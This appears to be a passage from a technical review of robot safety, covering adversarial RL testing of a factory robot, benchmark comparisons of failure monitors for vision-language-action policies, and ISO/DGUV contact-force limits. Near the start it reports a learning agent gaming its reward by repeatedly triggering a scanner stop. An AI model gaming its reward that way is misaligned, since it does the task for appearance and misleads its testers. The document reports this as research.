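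Distance checks can fail in situations their designers did not consider. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, searched for such situations involving a mobile robot that carries parts around a car factory. Ceiling cameras track the robot and the workers, and the robot's controller predicts where the workers will walk and steers around them. As a backup, laser scanners stop the robot if anything enters the fields they cover.

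The researchers connected the real control program to a simulator and used reinforcement learning to control a simulated worker, not the robot. The worker could walk at up to 1.5 m/s and turn at up to 90 degrees per second, and earned rewards for getting close to the moving robot and especially for colliding with it. Walking into a stationary robot, or into a moving one from behind, did not count as a safety failure. The researchers used three starting positions and three scanner settings (no scanner, a 1.25 m field and a 2 m field). Each search tried up to 20,000 walks.

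The searches found collisions even with the larger scanner field. In one case, the worker had learned to approach through a gap between two fields. The fixed rule worked as designed, but the robot did not stop because the scanners did not cover the gap.

The best version of the learning-based search found more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons, but it mostly found the same flaws more often rather than different kinds of collision. Huck and colleagues sorted collisions into nine types by features such as direction and speed. Across the six set-ups with a scanner, the best search found 38 of the 54 possible combinations of set-up and type, compared with 35 for random walking.

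Another version of the search found a way to collect rewards without causing a collision. A collision earned 100 to 200 points, but each moment near the moving robot also earned up to one point. The worker learned to step in front of the robot, trigger the scanner, step back so that the robot restarted, and repeat this until time ran out. For the tester, this was a failure of the search, because the scanner stopped the robot as intended each time.

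Ending such walks early reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers then rewarded only the riskiest moment of each walk, so repeated near misses brought no extra reward. The behaviour disappeared, and the average computing time per search fell from 42–78 hours to 20–53 hours, depending on the set-up.

The number of collisions in these searches cannot be used to estimate how often the robot would hit someone in the factory, because real workers do not try to get hit. The simulation also left out random measurement errors, so it could reveal flaws in the control program and the scanner layout, but not cases where a camera loses track of a worker.

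## Comparisons of monitors on recorded robot runs

Testing several detectors on a moving robot takes a new set of runs for each one, and no two runs go exactly alike. Researchers who study finished policies therefore often record one set of runs and then apply all the detectors, which they usually call monitors, to it. The comparisons below date from 2025 and 2026, and most concern vision-language-action models.

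### Scoring accuracy and earliness

Researchers run a policy many times without intervening and label each rollout a success or a failure. They use some rollouts to train the monitors and some successful ones to set thresholds, usually by conformal calibration. They then replay the remaining rollouts to each monitor step by step and note when it first raises an alarm. Every monitor is tested on the same rollouts, so none can score well just by getting easier ones.

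The usual score, balanced accuracy, gives equal weight to caught failures and undisturbed successes. It ignores when the alarm came, so Römer and colleagues proposed time-weighted accuracy. A caught failure then counts as 1 − t/T instead of 1, where t is the time of the first alarm and T is the length of the run:

time-weighted accuracy = ½ × [(sum of 1 − t/T over caught failures) / (number of failures) + share of successes without an alarm].

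Suppose the bin arm's recordings contain 10 failures and 10 successes. Monitor A detects 8 failures, each three quarters of the way through the run, and raises 1 false alarm. Monitor B detects 7 failures, each a quarter of the way through, and raises 2 false alarms.

| | Balanced accuracy | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85 | (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.55 |
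| Monitor B | (0.7 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.75 | (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.66 |

A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5 on both balanced accuracy and time-weighted accuracy, as does one that raises an alarm at the start of every run. A monitor that identifies every failure correctly, but only at the last step, scores 1 on balanced accuracy and 0.5 on time-weighted accuracy.

The best realistic score for a monitor depends on how long the recording continues after a failure begins. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* reports figures for OpenVLA, a widely used vision-language-action model. In simulation, failed runs continued to a step limit, and 64 to 66% of their frames came after the failure began. A monitor that reacted exactly when the failure began and raised no false alarms would have a time-weighted accuracy of about 0.82. On a real robot, the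 operator stopped failing attempts early, so only 9 to 14% of the frames came after the failure began, and the same monitor would score about 0.56. Scores from different collections of runs are therefore hard to compare.

### What the monitors measure

Many policies plan a short series of actions, carry out the first part and then plan again. Suppose the bin arm plans 16 steps, carries out 8 and plans another 16. The last 8 steps of the old plan cover the same period as the first 8 steps of the new one. A monitor called STAC draws many random versions of both plans from the policy and scores how much the old versions differ from the new ones over this period. The score rises if the arm keeps switching between a grasp on the left and one on the right.

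STAC would miss a robot that steadily repeats a useless movement. Sentinel, the system in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, therefore combines STAC with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing. Römer and colleagues also criticise STAC for giving high scores when a policy chooses between two valid ways of doing a task.

Two other monitors measure how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. RND (random network distillation) scores how badly a trained network matches a fixed random one. For logpZO, Xu and colleagues train a network to turn random noise into the policy's internal summaries of observations from successful runs. Running this network in reverse turns familiar summaries back into typical noise and unfamiliar ones into extreme values. The score is the sum of the squared outputs.

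FIPER, the monitor of Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only if both RND's score and the scatter of the policy's proposed actions are high. It sums each score over the most recent steps, so one odd frame rarely triggers an alarm.

SAFE is a learned risk predictor. A small network takes the internal features that a policy computes just before it outputs an action and turns them into a failure score. The SAFE-MLP version scores each step separately and adds up the results, while SAFE-LSTM has a memory of earlier steps. Training requires failed runs, but not labels for when each failure began. *SAFE* reports that the features of failing runs lay close together even when the tasks were different, which was the reason for expecting one classifier to work on tasks absent from its training data.

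Römer and colleagues compared running totals of a score with scores from recent steps only. The totals detected failures late, and mostly because failed runs lasted longer. SAFE-MLP also uses a running total, so the length of a run may contribute to its score.

### Why researchers resample one model

A true ensemble would require several separately trained policies. π0.5, one of the policies in these comparisons, has 3.6 billion parameters, so an ensemble of five would require training and running 18 billion parameters. But π0.5 samples its actions from a learned distribution, so a single copy can generate 32 different candidate actions for the same moment.

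The scatter of these proposals differs from disagreement between separately trained models. It includes harmless variety, such as passing an obstacle on either side. A policy that has learned something wrong may also make the same bad proposal 32 times, while a separately trained policy might propose something different.

Resampling avoids the cost of training more policies but still takes time while the robot is running. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, measured the time per check with π0.5 on a data-centre graphics processor. Their own monitor, ReAP, has two parts, a detector and a predictor. The times include running the policy wherever the monitor needs its output:

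| Monitor | Action samples | Time per check | Failed runs needed for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (π0.5 alone) | 1 | 67 ms | – |
| SAFE-MLP | 1 | 67 ms | Yes |
| LogpZO | 1 | 77 ms | No |
| RND | 1 | 83 ms | No |
| STAC | 32 | 224 ms | No |
| FIPER | 32 | 225 ms | No |
| ReAP detector | 0 | 10 ms | Yes |
| ReAP predictor | 1 | 81 ms | Yes |

At 224 ms per check, the policy could plan again at most four times a second instead of about fifteen. The slowdown depends on the policy and the number of samples. In *SAFE*, drawing 10 samples instead of 1 slowed π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) by a factor of 1.5 and its variant π0-FAST by a factor of 2.2.

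The cheapest monitors to run thus need failed runs, which can be costly to collect.

### How ReAP predicts the result of an action

ReAP's detector estimates risk from the current camera images. A fixed, pre-trained vision network converts the images into features, a trainable network compresses the features into a short summary, and a final layer turns the summary into a risk between 0 and 1. During training, the target is 0 throughout a successful run and rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a failed run. An image 40% of the way through a failed run has a target of about 0.4, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

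The predictor takes the same summary and the actions the policy has just proposed, and estimates what the summary will be after the robot carries them out. The detector's final layer converts this estimate into a future risk. The predictor learns from recorded runs, because they contain the image that followed each series of actions. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the future risk crosses its threshold.

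Suppose the gripper is hovering over the bin's rim. The detector assigns a low risk because the image looks normal. If the policy proposes to descend 10 cm, the predictor may estimate a summary like those near the end of failed runs, which would trigger the alarm before the arm moves.

Liu and colleagues checked whether the predictor uses the proposed actions. When they replaced the actions with those from another run of the same task, the predictor's time-weighted accuracy on OpenVLA fell from 0.683 to 0.618. Training it with all actions set to zero reduced the score to 0.520.

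### ReAP's results in simulation

The main tests used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks in simulation. OpenVLA succeeded in 54% of its runs and π0 in 80%. For each policy, Liu and colleagues trained the monitors on 300 runs and tested them on another 150. They averaged the results over five thresholds, with target false-alarm rates from 5 to 25%. The shares of failures caught and of false alarms in the table follow from their published scores and alarm times:

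| Monitor | OpenVLA: time-weighted | OpenVLA: balanced | OpenVLA: caught / false alarms | π0: time-weighted | π0: balanced | π0: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 0.701 | 0.770 | 81% / 27% | 0.780 | 0.865 | 78% / 5% |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.622 | 0.687 | 49% / 12% | 0.758 | 0.869 | 84% / 11% |
| RND | 0.584 | 0.715 | 67% / 24% | 0.751 | 0.874 | 84% / 9% |
| FIPER | 0.559 | 0.808 | 68% / 7% | 0.683 | 0.866 | 85% / 12% |
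| SAFE-LSTM | 0.502 | 0.528 | 16% / 11% | 0.724 | 0.871 | 90% / 16% |
| LogpZO | 0.475 | 0.531 | 30% / 24% | 0.714 | 0.862 | 84% / 12% |
| STAC | – | – | – | 0.490 | 0.578 | 94% / 79% |

On OpenVLA, ReAP had the best time-weighted accuracy and FIPER the best balanced accuracy. FIPER rarely interrupted successful runs, but its alarms in failed runs came almost three quarters of the way through the run on average. ReAP caught more failures and caught them much earlier, but it raised a false alarm in about a quarter of successful runs. The average target false-alarm rate was 15%, but it applied separately to the detector and the predictor, and either could raise the alarm.

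FIPER may also have been at a disadvantage because OpenVLA normally outputs a single fixed action. To get varied proposals, Liu and colleagues drew several actions with random decoding, fitted a normal distribution to them and sampled from it. STAC could not be used because OpenVLA plans only one step at a time, so its plans never overlap.

The monitors' results were closer on π0. RND, which was trained only on successful runs, nearly equalled SAFE-MLP, so examples of failure gave SAFE-MLP little advantage. ReAP caught fewer failures than either but raised about half as many false alarms.

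The other two tests used simulated two-armed tasks, with a separate set of eight for each policy. On π0.5, ReAP again had the highest time-weighted accuracy (0.701), followed by RND (0.667), LogpZO and FIPER (both 0.645) and SAFE-MLP (0.589), while FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy. On Fast-WAM, ReAP scored 0.651 and SAFE-LSTM was second with 0.578, while RND, second on π0.5, scored only 0.537.

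ReAP's lead doesn't seem to come from predicting far ahead. On OpenVLA, the predictor forecast only one step ahead and scored 0.683, close to the detector's 0.671. On π0, predicting 1, 10 or 30 steps ahead gave scores of 0.745, 0.755 and 0.736. The predictor and detector caught partly different failures. In one OpenVLA test with 75 failures, the predictor caught 17 that the detector missed, and the detector caught 4 that the predictor missed.

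In the version that worked best, the threshold depended on the share of the run completed. That share can be calculated for a recording, but during a live run the total length is unknown and has to be assumed. When Liu and colleagues used elapsed time instead, the detector's time-weighted accuracy fell from 0.671 to 0.535 on OpenVLA and from 0.750 to 0.690 on π0.

### Early alarms and lucky alarms

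An alarm halfway through a run may come before or after the failure begins, so Liu and colleagues used a vision-language model to estimate when each failure began. Among the failures ReAP caught, its alarm came an average of 8% of the run before the estimated start on OpenVLA and 4.5% before it on π0, or about 43 and 24 frames in a failed run of 535 frames. SAFE-MLP's alarms came 5% and 2% of the run after the estimated start, and FIPER's came 49% and 18% after it.

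These averages can make a monitor that raises many alarms look better than it is, because an alarm raised for no good reason early in a run that later fails still counts as an early warning. Diff-DAgger, which measures uncertainty from the policy's training objective, had the longest average lead time on π0, at 12% of the run. But it raised a false alarm in about 93% of successful runs, so most of its early warnings were probably unrelated to the coming failure.

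*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared five monitors at a fixed false-alarm rate, allowing alarms in 5% of successful simulated runs. The highest share of failures any monitor had caught was 11% a quarter of the way through the run, 37% halfway through and 77% by the end. At this strict setting, the monitors therefore caught most failures in the second half of the run or missed them.

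### Tests on real robots

Liu and colleagues also tested ReAP on a robot with two arms and three cameras, controlled by π0.5. The detector and predictor ran while the robot folded cloth, stacked plates or picked up cubes, and the researchers later replayed the same runs to the other monitors. Each task had its own trained monitor and 40 test runs. The entries are time-weighted accuracy followed by balanced accuracy:

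| Monitor | Picking cubes | Stacking plates | Folding cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 0.718 / 0.800 | 0.818 / 0.900 | 0.603 / 0.713 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.572 / 0.681 | 0.801 / 0.892 | 0.624 / 0.688 |
| FIPER | 0.668 / 0.800 | 0.671 / 0.759 | 0.508 / 0.513 |
| LogpZO | 0.547 / 0.632 | 0.754 / 0.893 | 0.541 / 0.650 |
| RND | 0.608 / 0.695 | 0.597 / 0.721 | 0.566 / 0.664 |
| STAC | 0.518 / 0.546 | 0.599 / 0.721 | 0.542 / 0.613 |

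ReAP had a clear lead only on the cube task. The policy stacked the plates successfully 75% of the time, which suggests about 10 failures among the 40 test runs. Detecting one more failure would raise balanced accuracy by 0.05 at a given threshold, far more than the differences among ReAP, LogpZO and SAFE-MLP on that task.

### Rankings that change between studies

Two other studies tested RND, LogpZO and SAFE-MLP with the same two policies on LIBERO-10. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, also used time-weighted accuracy. The original *SAFE* study used a ranking score, the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. Both scores are for tasks included in the training data:

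| Monitor | OpenVLA: Liu and colleagues | OpenVLA: Park and colleagues | OpenVLA: *SAFE* (ranking) | π0: Liu and colleagues | π0: Park and colleagues | π0: *SAFE* (ranking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.622 | 0.630 | 0.727 | 0.758 | 0.688 | 0.735 |
| RND | 0.584 | 0.493 | 0.526 | 0.751 | 0.629 | 0.719 |
| LogpZO | 0.475 | 0.594 | 0.616 | 0.714 | 0.691 | 0.768 |

SAFE-MLP outperformed RND in all three studies. Liu and colleagues found that RND outperformed LogpZO on both policies, but the other two studies found the reverse. LogpZO also outperformed SAFE-MLP on π0 in the original SAFE study.

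Differences in training may explain part of this. Liu and colleagues trained RND and LogpZO only on successful runs, as their inventors intended. In the other two studies, the researchers also trained both methods on failed runs. In the SAFE study, for example, they trained one model on successes and another on failures and used the difference between their scores.

Liu and colleagues also trained SAFE-MLP with their gradually rising targets. With the usual label of 1 for every step of a failed run, its balanced accuracy on OpenVLA was 0.797 and its time-weighted accuracy was 0.498. The rising targets lowered balanced accuracy to 0.687 and raised time-weighted accuracy to 0.622. Using the usual labels instead could thus have moved SAFE-MLP from second place to near the bottom of the time-weighted ranking.

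In their own tests, Römer and colleagues found that FIPER had the best average time-weighted accuracy over five tasks, 0.65 compared with 0.60 for LogpZO and 0.57 for STAC. Its lead came from two real-robot tasks, folding a rope and pushing a chair. In each of the three simulated tasks, at least one older method scored slightly higher. FIPER caught 91% of all failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs, although the researchers had set its thresholds for 1 to 10%. The tests included successful runs with changed objects, and the best-scoring type of threshold had no proven bound on the false-alarm rate. With a type that has such a bound, FIPER caught 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs.

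Xu and colleagues found that LogpZO was the best of the scores they tried, but they tested it on policies that each did a single task. According to *SAFE*, RND and LogpZO fit their training tasks too closely to monitor a policy that does many tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. LogpZO's ranking score fell from 0.904 on familiar tasks to 0.634 on new ones, while SAFE-MLP's fell only from 0.930 to 0.896.

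ReAP had more trouble with new tasks. Liu and colleagues trained six monitors on seven of the LIBERO-10 tasks and tested them on the other three. All six had time-weighted scores between 0.523 and 0.568, close to the 0.5 of a monitor that never raises an alarm, even though the thresholds were set with runs from the new tasks. ReAP scored highest, but its lead was smaller than the variation between its training runs. It transferred better to a new policy. A version trained on OpenVLA's runs scored 0.746 on π0, compared with 0.780 for one trained on π0's runs.

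*SAFECAST* (2026) found that SAFE-style monitors were less reliable when the images or the wording of the instructions changed, unless their training and calibration runs included such changes.

### Three newer monitors

Park and colleagues tried to make better use of failed runs in training. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, labelling every step a failure teaches the monitor that a good grasp is risky. Instead of labelling each step, their method trains the monitor so that its highest score in a failed run exceeds its highest score in a successful one by a set margin. It also finds the point where the score rises most sharply and trains the monitor to give higher scores after that point than before it. On new tasks with OpenVLA, the method achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.834, compared with 0.775 for SAFE-MLP, and a time-weighted accuracy of 0.663,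 compared with 0.590.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that needs no failed runs and only one sample of the policy's actions. One part measures how far the policy's internal features are from their average in the training data, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. The other compares overlapping plans, as STAC does, but uses only one version of each. The monitor raises an alarm if either part does. With π0.5, the monitor increased the time per planning step from 77 to 78 ms.

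Their tests on a large simulated benchmark found that the monitors' scores depended on which of two policies controlled the robot. A score of 1 means the monitor ranked every failed run above every successful one. STAC averaged 1.00 with X-VLA, a smaller vision-language-action model, but only 0.45 with π0.5. VLA-FAIL scored 0.94 with X-VLA and 0.72 with π0.5. A ranking of monitors on one policy may therefore be a poor guide to their ranking on another.

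In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj and colleagues fit a linear formula that estimates the remaining share of the task from the policy's internal features. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, half of the task should remain after 10 seconds. An estimate of 0.8 at that point means the robot is 0.3 behind schedule, and the monitor raises an alarm if this lag exceeds a threshold. Training needs only successful runs, because their timing gives the remaining share at each moment.

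In simulation, this formula almost matched SAFE-MLP, with a ranking score of 0.909 compared with 0.930. On a real robot with six tasks, the formula's published average for ranking individual moments was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for LogpZO. However, averaging the six published task scores gives 0.72 for the formula and 0.76 for LogpZO, so which method scores higher depends on how the tasks are combined.

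### Missing comparisons and missing harm

None of the papers on ReAP, FIPER, SAFE, Hide-and-Seek, VLA-FAIL and Progress Probes includes an ensemble of separately trained policies in its comparisons. Seligmann and colleagues mention ensemble variance as an earlier method but do not test it. Römer and colleagues cite a study in which RND did better than ensembles, but this is at best indirect evidence about robot policies of this size. STAC's poor results are therefore evidence against one way of resampling a single policy, not against ensembles.

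The comparisons also leave out torque limits and momentum observers, which would be useful to include because they detect a different kind of problem. A momentum observer could respond within milliseconds if the gripper jammed against the bin wall, but it would not react to a block placed gently in the wrong tray.

Almost all of the labels record whether the robot completed its task. If the bin arm lifts the object but bruises a worker's hand on the way, the run counts as a success, and an alarm raised at the moment of contact counts as false. A run in which the arm stops safely short of the object counts as a failure.

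Some of the tasks Bhardwaj and colleagues tested come closer to physical damage, because the robot had to avoid spilling something or pushing a spoon off a plate. Their monitor's ranking score was 0.92 for carrying an open bag of candy, 0.81 for the spoon task and 0.66 for carrying an open bag of coffee. For pouring coffee beans it was 0.26, far worse than guessing. As a possible explanation, they suggest that beans can spill by chance during a normal movement and take up only a small part of the image. The same method scored 0.84 on pouring when that task was missing from its training data. With only 20 test runs per task, neither pouring score is reliable.

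Seligmann and colleagues warn that their monitor can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instructions. They add that robots near people cannot rely on the monitor's predictions alone for safety.

### What an alarm would have changed

Liu and colleagues logged ReAP's alarms on the real robot but let every run continue, so nobody knows which failures stopping the robot would have prevented.

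Figures from Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the time an automatic stop would save. They estimate that a failing run that continues to its time limit wastes a fifth of the time a reset takes, while a false alarm wastes about 1.1 resets. In 100 OpenVLA runs, 46 would fail, and ReAP would save about two thirds of the wasted time, or 46 × 0.2 × 0.67 ≈ 6 resets. It would also interrupt about 15 successful runs, wasting about 16 resets. With π0, it would save about 2 resets and waste about 4. Resets may take less time on another robot, and the estimate again leaves out injury and breakage.

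In *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model checks the robot's plan before the robot starts and compares images from before and after each step. If the model finds an error, the robot makes a new plan or repeats the step. This increased task success in simulation and on a real robot, which is direct evidence that combining a monitor with a response helps.

They also avoided most of the work of collecting failures. In simulation, they altered successful movements so that, for example, the gripper failed to close. For real recordings, they left the movement unchanged and either altered the written instruction or replaced the final image with the first one. The resulting 36,000 examples teach the model to recognise a step that did not achieve its goal. But the model checks a step only after the robot has finished it, too late to stop the arm from hitting someone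 during the step.

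## Safety rules and reports from robots in use

Recorded runs show which monitor would have raised an alarm, but not how a robot and the people around it behave over months of work. Evidence about this long-term behavior comes from safety standards, operators' accounts and accident investigations. These sources cover real workplaces but have no control group, and accident records leave out the days when the protection worked.

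### Working practice with robots that learn

For arms that learn to grasp, Ibarz and colleagues use a program that chooses each action from a random sample of candidates. It rejects any candidate that would take the arm outside the space above the bin or break a geometric limit, and it can also limit the arm's speed. This geometric check does not cover the objects in the bin, so a force-torque sensor at the wrist stops the motion when the arm hits something. The learning algorithm treats this as an action that had less effect than usual, and training continues. Ibarz and colleagues consider this combination workable for tasks where little keeps moving after the arm stops.

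Ibarz and colleagues train their walking robots in simulation, with random pushes and varied physical properties, and test them extensively there. Occasionally a robot that passed every test still misbehaves in reality, and checks on self-collision, power, torque or acceleration shut it down. The researchers don't say how often this happened or how often the checks reacted too late. Their account is good evidence that experienced teams keep simple checks as a last resort, but not of how much damage the checks prevented.

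One grasping policy lost 5% of its performance within as few as 800 grasps on a single robot because the gripper's fingers had degraded. By comparison, further training used 28,000 grasps across seven arms, or 4,000 per arm. In extreme cases, a walking policy stopped working after a few weeks because the robot's mechanics had changed. The ceiling lights also switched off automatically for part of the night, which left the cameras with very dark images.

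Changes in hardware or lighting matter for every detector whose threshold comes from earlier runs. A monitor calibrated on new fingers in daylight may flag worn fingers or a dark room as a fault, or may stop flagging them if engineers keep recalibrating it. Gearbox wear also shifts the residual of a momentum observer.

### Force stops and supervisors in a larger fleet

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that sent one-armed mobile robots through offices, kitchens and cafeterias to collect training data. Over seven months, 53 robots in four buildings recorded about 77,000 episodes, with more than 20 robots running at the busiest times. A language model proposed tasks and rejected those that broke written rules, such as a ban on handling knives. Because language models cannot guarantee safety, the team added conventional protection. Each robot had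 a physical emergency stop and paused when the force on its joints passed a threshold. Staff also removed objects that a robot could not handle safely.

At least one person had to keep all the robots in sight unless a barrier enclosed the workspace. One person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones. The supervisors also operated robots by remote control to record demonstrations, and presumably could not watch the other robots closely then.

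The fleet is weaker evidence about learned policies than its size suggests:

| What controlled the arm | Episodes | Share of all episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking program | 73,293 | 94.8% | 21% |
| Person, by remote control | 3,060 | 4.0% | 82% |
| RT-2, a vision-language-action model | 936 | 1.2% | 4.7% |

Even if none of the 936 RT-2 episodes had hurt anyone, the true injury rate could have been as high as about one in 300 episodes (at 95% confidence, if the episodes were independent). The team's list of safety measures omits the force threshold and the number of pauses it caused, so other operators cannot copy the setting or work out its false-alarm rate.

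Human supervision has physical limits too. Ibarz and colleagues recall two projects, one with a hockey puck and one with a walking robot, in which people had to reset the scene by hand. Both stopped after fewer than 1,000 trials because the people doing the resets developed back pain. An alarm that calls for a manual reset therefore takes up the robot's time and adds to the physical strain on people.

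### What the standards require where contact is possible

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and part 2 is for those who integrate robots into a workplace. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, added limits for contact between robots and people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopts these limits unchanged, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). It also applies the term "collaborative" only to an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings, and no longer to a robot by itself. An arm that is harmless with a padded gripper may be dangerous when it holds a screwdriver.

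The first part of the standard excludes service robots that interact with the public, consumer products for the home and applications on mobile platforms, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). The second part excludes places open to the public, according to ISO. A mobile robot in an office cafeteria would therefore be largely outside the standard's scope.

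The rules limit both the force and the pressure of contact, and a robot fails if it exceeds either limit. Force matters most for broad, padded surfaces, and pressure for edges and corners. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), published by Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), gives the full table. The force limit for clamping is 140 N for the hand, 160 N for the forearm and 65 N for the face. Most limits double for a brief impact, but those for the skull, forehead and face do not, and the layout has to prevent contact with the head wherever possible.

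The pressure limits come from a study of 100 people who reported when pressure began to hurt. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, which implies that most of them already felt pain at that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. ISO/TS 15066 notes that its values "are expected to evolve" (ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016)). DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that researchers have since measured how people respond to real impacts and passed the results to the standards committees.

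### From a force limit to a permitted speed

A force limit becomes a speed limit through a simple model in which the robot and the body part are two masses with a spring between them. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, give the formula and the values for each body region:

v = F / √(μ·k), with μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R).

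F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, m_H is the body part's effective mass and m_R is the robot's effective mass. The specification's estimate of m_R is the full payload mass plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts.

Suppose the bin arm has 20 kg of moving parts and carries 1 kg, including the gripper. Then m_R = 20/2 + 1 = 11 kg. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. If the hand is free to move away, μ = 0.57 kg and the force limit for a brief impact is 280 N, so

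v = 280 / √(0.57 × 75,000) ≈ 1.36 m/s.

A hand against the bin wall cannot move away. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its mass as infinite in that case, which makes μ equal to the robot's 11 kg. The permitted speed falls sharply:

| Contact | Force limit | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Free hand | 280 N | 1.36 m/s |
| Trapped hand, limit for a brief peak | 280 N | 0.31 m/s |
| Trapped hand, limit for lasting contact | 140 N | 0.15 m/s |
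| Trapped hand under an edge with 0.5 cm² of contact | 95 N | 0.10 m/s |

The last row uses the pressure limit for the back of the hand, 190 N/cm². For two commercial arms, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives speeds of 0.26 and 0.32 m/s at the 280 N limit. These are much closer to the figures for a trapped hand than to the figure for a free hand.

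Whether the arm may move at 0.31 or only 0.15 m/s where it could trap a hand depends partly on the detector. DGUV's guidance accepts a brief peak above 140 N in the first half second of a clamping accident, provided that the peak stays below the short-term limit and the lasting force does not exceed 140 N. In the spring model, the force peaks about 19 ms after contact, so many of the detectors in the bench tests would react too late to reduce the peak, but they would have time to make the arm release the hand within the half second. A force stop can therefore justify the higher speed only if the arm releases the hand instead of freezing in place.

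Some people read the specification differently. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) points out that the specification defines a brief contact in one place by whether the body part can recoil and in another by how long the force lasts. An engineer who follows the first definition would apply the 140 N limit to the trapped hand from the start.

The model has other weaknesses. At 1.36 m/s the arm has about 10 joules of kinetic energy, nearly 40 times the energy limit for a free hand in the experiments of Römer and colleagues. The formula allows this because only about 0.5 joules goes into compressing the hand before it moves away. The calculation leaves out a second impact against the bin wall. Zanella and colleagues warn that the estimate of the robot's mass is often too cautious, but that in some postures it is too low and the permitted speed may be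 unsafe.

### Measurement and validation

Because of these uncertainties, engineers have to measure the contact. DGUV's guidance describes a fixed device that stands in for the body part. It has a spring of the right stiffness, padding for some body regions, and sensors for force and pressure. The robot hits this device in the situations the risk assessment identified. If the force is too high, engineers usually lower the robot's force and speed limits. If the pressure is still too high, they have to change the design, for example by adding padding or enlarging the contact surface.

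A force measurement is valid only if the limits active during the test are dependable. Suppose an arm passes the test at 0.15 m/s because ordinary software slows it near people. If that software crashes, the arm may hit someone at 1 m/s, with a force the test didn't measure. DGUV therefore lets engineers rely only on limits that are designated safety functions. They must switch off any other limit during the measurement or assume the worst possible force, speed and range.

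Wear, a crash, a new part or a new program can change the contact forces, so the guidance calls for inspections about once a year and new measurements after such changes. This is hard to apply to a robot that learns, because each training update is in effect a new program. The guidance is also written for planned paths, which let engineers choose a few contacts to measure, whereas a learned policy may reach the same object by a different path each time. The practical solution is to measure at the highest speed and force that separate, validated limits allow, whatever the policy commands.

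### Whether a learned detector can be a safety function

DGUV's guidance does not mention learned detectors, so it does not explicitly ban them, but its general requirements are difficult for them to meet. Safety functions must meet category 3 and performance level d of ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems. In category 3, a single fault must not disable the function, which usually requires two channels that check each other. Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

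Engineers normally calculate the rate of dangerous failures from data on the parts. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens example in which an emergency stop button and a safety controller together have about six dangerous failures per billion hours. For the heavy switches that cut the power, the calculation starts from the number of switching cycles they last. A neural network has no comparable figure, because it may overlook a hand in an unusual glove even when every component is working.

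To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a detector fails dangerously less than once per million hours, engineers would need to run it for about three million hours without such a failure. This would take twenty robots running day and night about 17 years, and the result might no longer hold if the detector were retrained.

A learned detector or an uncertified rule-based check can still run as an additional layer, as long as the robot would meet its limits without it. Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a cell in which a humanoid robot moves a small cube between two stations, and a certified light curtain guards the open side. The robot also has a laser-based obstacle stop, but they leave it out of the safety case because nobody has established its reliability or its independence from the rest of the system. They similarly say that another team's learned monitor, which predicts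 whether a humanoid can still stop safely, provides "a probabilistic confidence rather than a certifiable guarantee".

Better detection cannot ensure that the robot in their cell stops safely. An industrial arm normally reaches a safe state when its power is cut, but a walking humanoid falls over. The light curtain and the safety controller can reliably send a stop command, but the robot then has to keep its balance using its own control policy, which runs on a computer without a safety rating. The team therefore does not claim certification for the whole chain.

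A possible compromise is to use AI before the robot runs and fixed rules while it runs. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn written safety regulations into conditions that a program can test. Two computers then run in parallel so that the system can tolerate the failure of one. The team presents its prototype as a step towards category 3 and performance level d, not as a certified product. The prototype still relies on AI to recognise what its cameras see, and the team acknowledges that this recognition is probabilistic.

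### When the protection was there and people still died

Most accident investigations concern conventional industrial robots, whose safety rules are far simpler than those a learned policy would need. The investigations show how these rules fail when people have to keep production going.

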